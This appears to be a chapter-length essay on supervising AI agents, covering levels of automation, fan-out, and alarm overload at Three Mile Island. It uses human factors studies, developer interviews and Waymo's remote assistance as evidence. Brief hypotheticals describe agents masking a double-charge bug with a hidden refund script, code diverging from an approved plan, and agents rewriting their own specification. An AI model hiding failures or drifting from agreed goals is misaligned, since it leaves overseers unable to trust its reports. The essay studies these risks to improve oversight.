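A remedy can also add to the problem. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies of the human factors profession, such as training and procedures. A thoughtful question before each approval may work for a week, but a supervisor who has to answer it 50 times a day may start answering without thinking.

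Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that such measures are unnecessary because people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not rule adaptation out. They partly agree that better displays and explanations would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session.

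A more radical objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. One reply is that this depends on future advances, and that training on users' ratings won't produce well-aligned AI because users prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these encourage them to rely on AI too much. The point about ratings applies only to alignment methods that depend on them.

### Knowing the goal and the result, but not the steps

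Suppose the move to the new payment company finishes on time. The programmer knows the goal, which is that every customer pays the right amount once. They check the accounts each morning for a week and find that the totals match, but they don't know any of the steps that led from the goal to this result.

This programmer has some situation awareness of the shop, but almost none of the run. At noon on the second day, they would not have known whether it was safe to stop the agents, since some customers might by then have had active subscriptions with both companies. They also know little about what will happen later. Perhaps the new system charged some people twice, and the agents, unable to find the cause, wrote a script that refunds the second charge every night. The totals would match every morning until a holiday sale produced more refunds than the script could handle. Bainbridge warned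 of this in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

Bainbridge doubted that a person could oversee a computer by judging its results. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge at a "meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, Bainbridge argues, the person monitoring it has an impossible task.

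That is too strong as a general rule, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. The programmer can compare the old and new lists of subscriptions to confirm that none is missing, without knowing how the agents copied them. Not knowing the steps does little harm when someone can check the whole result and the run has left nothing else behind. Matching totals don't establish either of these, so they wouldn't reveal the refund script or a copy of the customers' details that an agent had left on a test server.

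If the programmer insisted on following every step, the computer would have to work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, as Bainbridge points out, even if these are less efficient. A two-day run might then take weeks. It would take less time to find out about the steps that still have effects: which new programs now run on their own, where customer data has gone, and which changes the shop can no longer reverse.

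## Dividing the work between person and machine

A supervisor who can't follow every step of a run has to choose which parts of the work to keep. In supervisory control, a machine does the moment-to-moment work itself, while a person directs it by setting goals, watching and intervening. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles among other machines, split the person's job into five functions. In the shop's move to a new payment company, they might look like this:

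1. Plan: the programmer decides what the move must achieve and what the agents may not touch.
2. Teach: they turn this into instructions and settings that the agents can work from.
3. Monitor: they check progress and notice the failed price test.
4. Intervene: they correct the tax setting or postpone the switch.
5. Learn: they add a rule about tax to the standing instructions for the next run.

Gaps in planning make monitoring harder. If the programmer never mentions that the old prices include tax, somebody has to discover it during the run. AI agents can also take over parts of the supervisor's job, such as drafting the plan, writing instructions for subagents and reporting on their progress.

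### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a decision. In brief, their scale runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
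| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Levels of automation became a standard tool in the field. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of them. But a single number leaves out much of how the work is divided. An agent that suggests one repair is at level 4 whether it searched all of the shop's code or read only two files the programmer gave it.

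In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed a model that sets a level separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Suppose the agent that is repairing the double charge may read anything and edit a test copy of the shop, but needs approval before a change goes live. The model would classify it roughly like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the programmer does | Degree of automation |
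|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Chooses which files and logs to read | Can point it to a file | High |
| Analysing | Works out why customers pay twice | Reads its explanation | High |
| Deciding | Picks one repair and recommends it | Approves or rejects it | Medium |
| Acting | Edits and tests the copy, and publishes the change after approval | Nothing, unless something goes wrong | High |

The programmer makes the final decision, but the agent selected nearly everything the programmer knows about the problem. If the agent never opened the retry code, its recommendation won't mention it, and the programmer may approve a repair that fails there.

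The same pattern appears in military command, where the stakes are much higher. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Presenting options is only level 2 or 3 on the 1978 scale, but on the four-stage model the information gathering and much of the analysis are highly automated. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents may select their own tools and sources while they run, and that a system may gain subagents after it is certified. A classification of the shop's agent would likewise go out of date as soon as the agent started a subagent with access to the live site.

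### Asking first or acting unless stopped

Level 5 is an example of management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for permission. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the person stops it. The difference matters most when the person doesn't respond. If the agents are ready to start the midnight payments while the programmer is asleep, the shop collects no money that night under management by consent, but it may overcharge 9,000 people under management by exception.

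Neither arrangement guarantees that a person has thought about the action. Approval fatigue can turn consent into a formality, and a veto is useful only if the person can understand the action before the time runs out. Richard and colleagues warn that agents reduce the time available to intervene because they are opaque, adapt as they go and delegate to one another. They conclude that an operator's presence is not enough to establish oversight.

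A system can also use the type of action to determine when to ask for a person's approval. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. Its developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll a page without asking, since that is never irreversible, but the user must approve every file upload, which is always irreversible. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model decides in each case whether to ask. This saves the user many trivial requests, but a mistake by that model could let a harmful click through without anyone seeing it.

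Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no, neither of which lets a person say what the agent should do instead.

### When the automation fails

In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to test the "lumberjack effect", the prediction that automating more of a task helps more while the automation works and does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counted as more.

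The experiments measured such different things that the team converted their results to rankings and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If people do better with more automation in every pair, τ is +1. If they do better in two pairs and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

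| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The lumberjack effect appeared, but less consistently for failures than for routine work. Results for situation awareness were especially mixed. Five experiments found a loss, four found no change and two found a gain. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a small loss counts as much as a large one.

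The harm seemed to begin when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across six experiments that made this change, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. A possible reason is the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described. By this reasoning, an agent that explains the double charge and lets the programmer pick the repair is safer than one that picks it. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so the exact boundary is uncertain. The team also found no medium degree of automation that brought the benefits without the harm.

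Most of the people in these experiments were students. By contrast, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and handling failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system that guided the crew through its procedures kept working. They also object that the study did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.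 The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. However, Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work.

The objection about the valve is strong, but a supervisor of agents has to deal with two kinds of failure. Sometimes the payment company's server goes down and a working agent helps to find the fault. The nuclear experiment is evidence about this kind of failure. At other times the agent itself has misread the price list, and the lumberjack effect applies to failures like that.

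A later experiment challenges the idea that people are safe as long as they choose the action. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task. One form of automation highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict and left the person to separate them. A second form separated the aircraft itself. Each participant used one or both forms and encountered one automation failure.

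When only the automatic separation failed, people who also had the highlighting noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic separation alone, and they missed the failure less often. But people missed more when the highlighting failed. Compared with people whose only aid was automatic separation and whose aid failed, the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher for people whose only aid was the highlighting, and 15 points higher for people whose two aids failed together. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look. A programmer could just as easily rely on an agent's list of "files that need your attention" and stop looking at files that aren't on it.

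It is unclear how much of this research applies to AI agents. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, argues that the classic effects might persist, grow stronger or change when nearly a billion people use generative AI for all kinds of work. Pak overstates the contrast with earlier research by saying that researchers established these effects exclusively in trained operators, since only three of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis used experts. But the students in the other experiments had practised one narrow task, and nobody can practise everything a general-purpose agent might do.

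### Does one side's gain have to be the other's loss?

On a scale from 1 to 10, any authority the computer gains is authority the person loses. Critics of the scale object that good design can give both more authority. Suppose the shop's agents work overnight on a test copy of the site, and the programmer can undo any of their changes with one command. The agents are freer than if they had to ask about every edit. The programmer has more control over the result than someone who approves each edit on the live site but can't undo it.

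The objection is right about a run as a whole, but not about every decision in it. At midnight the payments either wait for the programmer's permission or go ahead without it. Somebody has to make the final decision about an action this hard to reverse, and the ten levels are still useful for describing who does.

The levels are less useful as a recipe for designing a whole system. In a separate commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that the results of automation probably depend on more than how people process information, the basis of the four stages. Sheridan came to doubt that dividing work between people and machines could become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

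### How developers divide the work

Software developers were going through such trial and error in the summer of 2025. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had experience with agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The researchers found four forms of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts.

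Some developers controlled their agents before prompting them, by setting limits and writing standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the file of basic instructions "the most important asset". Others used the default settings, and several felt they had little control over what an agent did in any case.

In joint planning, the developer and the agent agreed on an approach before the agent began. Developers asked the agent to justify its design, told it which of several methods to use, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves as a starting point. They also broke large tasks into small ones they could test separately. One developer had learned to do this after an agent left to work alone made an important technical decision in one part of the project, forgot it hours later, and decided differently elsewhere.

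The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, and noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly, so it was easy to wait for the result. Waiting is poorly suited to runs that last for days, because the agents may have built a great deal on an early mistake by the time the developer checks.

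Developers discussed reviewing the agent's code afterwards more than any other form of oversight, and how strictly they reviewed it depended on the task. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing took effort because they hadn't written the code, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a fault, they had to review the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

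Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run, shaped their four categories. The categories are therefore a convenient way to arrange the answers, and there may be other forms of oversight. But the categories do show that a study of review alone would miss much of the work.

### The shortcuts developers took

Dhanorkar and colleagues also identified four shortcuts in how developers reviewed finished work:

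- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. One said that he looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit".

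The researchers defend these shortcuts as necessary because no one can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. Skimming can work well for someone who knows the code, because an odd change stands out. Developers who trust an agent on an unfamiliar subject lack that knowledge, so they are least able to notice mistakes where they rely on the agent most.

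Treating the plan as a record is risky even for an expert. The plan for the double charge might include the correct instruction "reuse the stored number on every retry", while the code creates a new number each time. A programmer who reads only the plan would approve the repair and miss the fault. Tests might catch it, but only if one makes a payment fail and then retries it.

### Planning with an agent

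Magentic-UI builds joint planning into the software. The user types a request, and a lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear. The lead agent then writes a plan as a short list of steps in plain language, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and work begins only when the user accepts the plan. During the run, the screen shows which step the agents have reached, and the user can pause them or take over the web browser. If the plan stops working, the lead agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

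The reasoning is that a misunderstanding takes less work to correct before a run than after it. Users also know things that an agent can't guess. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a laptop charger and knows that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one. An agent that planned to search Amazon would have understood the request but still gone to the wrong shop.

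To measure the benefit, they ran the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, reading files and running code. A language model played the part of the user, commenting on plans and helping when asked:

| Set-up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user based on a stronger model | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user that had extra information about each task | 51.9% |

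The better-informed user raised the number of correct answers from about 49 to 84, although the agents asked it for help in only 10% of tasks. Not all of this gain came from planning. In 18% of tasks, or about 29, the agents gave no final answer and the simulated user gave one instead. The user's extra information also included a plan written by a person who had solved the problem. The experiment therefore shows that agents do better with a well-informed helper, but not how much of the improvement came from agreeing on a plan. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and stronger agents might need less help.

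The people who tried the system liked the planning, and many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Several found that the agents followed the plan, but three were disappointed that the agents did not incorporate their changes. People who accepted a plan did not always check the agents' work carefully later. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the aquarium's own site, but decided to trust it.

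These plans were also short. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, and the longest had nine. A user can read and remember two steps, but a plan for a two-day run might be as hard to take in as the reports the run produces.

A longer plan may also change after the supervisor approves it. In Intent, the system that Wroblewski described, agents can edit the specification they work from, which lets them correct a plan that turns out to be wrong. But if an agent changes "every customer pays once" to "the shop refunds any second charge", the finished work may match the specification and still not be what the programmer agreed to. To catch this, the programmer would need to keep a copy of the approved version and compare it with the current one.

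## How many AI agents one person can supervise

While one agent carries out an approved plan, its supervisor can start another. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers wanted one operator to direct several search robots at once, so they developed the concept of fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. Fan-out depends mainly on how long each robot can go without attention and how much attention it then needs.

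### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot left alone tends to become less effective over time because it meets an obstacle or drifts off course. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a robot can be left alone before its effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum. Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to the robot before leaving it alone again.

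An AI agent's neglect time can end in two ways. The agent repairing the shop's double charge may stop and ask whether it can change the database. Or it may misread a log and start rewriting the wrong file, which ends its neglect time even though it still appears to be working.

Suppose an agent works acceptably for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. It takes up 5 minutes in every 35, or a seventh of the supervisor's time, so one person can look after seven such agents. Olsen and Goodrich write this as the sum of the two times divided by the interaction time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use an equivalent form:

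fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 30/5 + 1 = 7

The division gives the number of other agents the supervisor can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first agent. That agent should count only if it keeps working during the interaction, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. Coding agents often stop while the programmer reviews their work, and in that case only six of the seven are working at any moment.

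The equation assumes that the agents are alike and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to the others. If two of the shop's agents need reviews of 5 and 10 minutes, a third that goes wrong after 12 minutes unattended can't safely be added, because the other two may keep the programmer busy for 15 minutes.

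Crandall and colleagues also point out that an operator who wants better performance has to return to each agent sooner, so every fan-out figure depends on how good the work has to be. A programmer who accepts rough prototypes can run more agents than one repairing a payment system, even with the same model.

### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood took the average number of robots that were moving as the measured fan-out:

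| How the robot handles obstacles | Dense maze (35% obstacles) | Sparser maze (22% obstacles) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first one | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around those it can detect | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out, as the equation predicts. Fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around the dense maze.

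Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The figures were too high, because people often stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust the robot to get around a small obstacle. Fan-out therefore depends partly on how much the operator trusts the robot, and misplaced trust would raise it just as a better robot would.

Slower robots also raised fan-out. With the simplest type, people kept 2.5 robots moving at the lowest speed but only 0.9 at three times that speed, because a slow robot takes longer to hit something. A programmer could likewise supervise more agents by choosing slower ones, but would not get more done.

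### Larger teams need longer interactions

Some of the interaction time grows with the number of robots, although the equation treats it as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, deciding what it should do, and giving it the instruction. With more robots, the person has a harder choice to make and more situations to remember. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining the context of each robot is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

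Suppose each additional agent adds half a minute to every interaction, because the programmer has more to sort through and remember. With five agents, an interaction takes 7 minutes and the equation gives a limit of 5.3, so five is feasible. With six, an interaction takes 7.5 minutes and the limit is 5, so six is too many. The extra time has reduced the largest feasible team from seven agents to five.

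### Why waits grow so quickly

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting after it needs help and before anyone attends to it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes, the limit falls from seven to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell present this as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction. The formula counts each minute of waiting as a minute of the supervisor's attention. That is reasonable if the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem, but harsh if they are helping another agent in the meantime.

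Waiting time itself depends on how busy the supervisor is. In a simple queue, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random around an average. The average wait is then:

waiting time = interaction time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

If each interaction takes 5 minutes, a supervisor who is busy half the time keeps each agent waiting 5 minutes on average. The average wait rises to 20 minutes when the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and 45 minutes at 90%. A burst of requests creates a backlog, and a supervisor who is busy 90% of the time has only six spare minutes an hour to clear it.

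A fixed team fares better than this formula suggests, since an agent that is already waiting makes no new requests. The figures below apply the same kind of queue to a team whose agents work alone for 30 minutes on average, need 5 minutes of attention on average, and stop until they get it:

| Agents | Time supervisor is busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 2.7 minutes | 3.2 |
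| 5 | 64% | 4.1 minutes | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 7.9 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 17.3 minutes | 5.7 |
| 14 | 99.8% | 35.2 minutes | 6.0 |

Going from seven agents to 14 gets roughly one more agent's worth of work done and makes the average wait more than four times as long. The supervisor may not be able to sustain even seven. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This supervisor would stay below that level with five agents but would be busy 74% of the time with six.

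When agents queue for one person's help, one agent's question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers at most one question per period. An agent preparing a sales report might ask which time zone defines a business day. If it could have found the answer itself, its question may delay another agent that needs the person.

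In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do while waiting for an answer can lead it to ask its supervisor sooner, because it loses less time by waiting. So agents that can do more independently may still place more demands on their supervisor.

### Waiting to be noticed

An agent may also wait because its supervisor doesn't realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured this kind of waiting separately from queueing. In their experiment, 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

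Drones waited 35 seconds on average when they had to queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice that any drone needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In typical cases, a drone circled because its operator had forgotten to order the next action, or flew into a threat area without the operator trying to redirect it.

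Operators also need time to rebuild their understanding of a drone's situation when they turn to it. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time. Their software tracked mouse movements and couldn't separate this time from the time spent solving the problem. An interface that shows which agent is waiting could help the programmer notice it sooner, but the programmer would still have to work out what that agent had been doing.

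The experiment compared four versions of the operators' schedule display. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% even in that version, and by as much as 67% in another. A version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them did badly because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. A programmer could make a similar mistake by rearranging a task board while an agent waits.

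The comparison between displays is weak because only three people used each version. Everyone supervised four drones, and Cummings and Mitchell calculated the capacities from the times they measured, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a fifth drone. In earlier simulations that they cite, one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending partly on how much the machines could do on their own.

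### One person for every 43 cars

In driverless taxi services, a few people already support many vehicles on public roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. The staff respond to requests for information from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice.

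This is the latest ratio Waymo has disclosed, and it may be out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026 but gave no new staffing figure. The ratio also counts the whole fleet, including any cars that are parked or charging.

It nevertheless sets an upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. Working without pause, the staff could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. The actual amount is unknown. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-vehicle companies he questioned in 2026 refused to say how often their remote staff step in.

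This ratio is not good evidence that a programmer could supervise 43 coding agents. A car requests help automatically, so nobody has to notice that it is in trouble. Its question is usually about the road in front of it, and presumably any free assistant can answer. But a coding agent's question about the shop's payment code may depend on what the agent decided an hour ago, and perhaps only one programmer knows enough to answer it.

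The arrangement also relies on the cars not all needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm, these requests rose far above usual and staff took longer to respond. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

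The cars got through most junctions without trouble. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and attributes the backlog to a concentrated spike in requests. But the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of which had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services, one of them delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

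Staffing based on average demand fails when one cause affects all the agents at once. For example, if a payment company changes its interface overnight, every coding agent whose tests use it may stop and need the same answer. One person may be able to supervise ten agents that each need 5 minutes of help in an average hour if the requests are spread out, but if all ten need help at nine o'clock, the last one waits 45 minutes.

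### Three ways for effort to grow

The fan-out equation compares agents by how much time each one needs. Research on robot teams also asks how the supervisor's effort changes as the team gets larger. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a framework by Lewis and colleagues with three classes, which suit AI agents too:

| How effort grows | Robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
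| Constant, written O(1) | The operator steers one robot and the rest keep formation | The programmer instructs a lead agent, which manages the team |
| In proportion to the number of robots, O(n) | Each robot searches its own area | Each agent works on a separate, unrelated task |
| Faster than the number of robots | Robots must coordinate with or avoid one another | Agents change parts of the code that depend on one another |

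Twice as many independent coding agents means about twice as many questions and reviews. With dependent agents, the programmer also has to consider how their work fits together, as with the four payment edits. Doubling the team from four agents to eight raises the number of pairs that might conflict from six to 28. Not every pair will need attention, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the team. Developers who keep agents out of one another's files, as most of those Long and colleagues interviewed did, are trying to keep their effort in proportion to the number of agents.

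A team can move from one class to another during a run. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some of the robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars before they could help the rest. In that situation, staff can no longer deal with each car separately. Waymo has since introduced a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so one instruction can replace many separate answers about individual signals.

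An agent-managed team belongs in the constant class only for giving instructions. The programmer can tell a lead agent "stop all work on refunds" in one sentence, whether it manages three agents or 30, but 30 agents produce more code to check. The lead agent could reduce the checking by reconciling conflicts and testing the combined result, but only if it does this reliably. If it assigns two agents incompatible versions of the payment key, the programmer has to untangle their work and is back to supervising dependent agents.

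### Keeping agents busy and catching their mistakes

The main objection to fan-out is that it measures how many agents stay active, not how many errors the supervisor catches. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving, which was reasonable in their simulation because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal. Olsen and Goodrich had already warned that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent that misunderstands its task can appear to make progress for hours if it never gets stuck.

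A higher fan-out can even come from worse supervision. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in ten pieces of work contains a fault, and that a 5-minute review catches 80% of faults while one half as long catches 50%. With the same 30 minutes of neglect time, the calculation is:

| | 5-minute reviews | 2.5-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 7 | 13 |
| Pieces of work an hour | 12 | 24 |
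| Faults an hour | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Faults missed an hour | 0.24 | 1.2 |

Shorter reviews double the output but let through five times as many faults. The hasty supervisor looks better if fan-out is the only measure. A fair comparison would have to set a minimum rate for catching faults and count the time needed to reach it as interaction time.

Remote assistance for cars has the same gap. The senator's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and kept moving, passing a school bus with its stop sign extended.

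*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. In terms of the queue, oversight is saturated when decisions that need a person arrive faster than the person can properly judge them, and adding more agents after that adds no oversight.

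Saturation was visible in San Francisco because the cars stopped. A supervisor can hide it by approving backlogged requests without reading them. The queue then stays short, the agents stay busy, and the measured fan-out goes up. Queue length won't reveal this, so a company would also have to test whether the supervisor still finds faults.

In 2026, developers running parallel coding agents mostly ran only a few at once. Of the 14 whom Long and colleagues interviewed, most usually ran two to four sessions at a time, including eight who ran three. The most each had ever run at once was generally between three and eight, though one described sending small, isolated tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer who ran five or six at a time was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". The developers started extra sessions mainly to fill time they would have spent waiting,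 so the numbers reflect habit and convenience as well as any limit on attention.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard to developers' existing tools. They had 16 developers do matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest moment. They also reported that they switched between tasks less and needed less effort to keep track of them.

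But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or successful at redirecting them. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that a tool can more easily help people keep up with more agents than help them correct those agents.

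## When an AI process should interrupt its supervisor

Every question an agent asks uses some of its supervisor's attention, and a person running several agents has little to spare. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes agents as shifting oversight from giving commands to allocating attention. An agent that never interrupts may do harm that its supervisor could have stopped, but if it interrupts constantly, the supervisor may stop reading its questions. Control-room engineers faced the problem of constant interruptions long before AI agents existed, most famously in a nuclear accident.

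### A hundred alarms at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 am on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, as designed, but its core was still hot and needed cooling water. A relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

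A light on their panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Meanwhile, water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam was pushing more water into the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. The operators saw the water level rising in the tank and inferred that the system was overfull, which their training had taught them to avoid. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open.

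Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the room when the accident began, told the Kemeny Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that even on ordinary days there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit.

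The operators did notice one sign of the open valve, but dismissed it. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was often close to 200°F anyway. The shift supervisor thought the high reading came from leftover heat.

The Kemeny Commission called the control room "seriously deficient under accident conditions", but also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on lessons from a similar incident. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the accident. The panel showed the reactor's pressure and temperature, but the operators had no direct indication that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

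### How many alarms a person can handle

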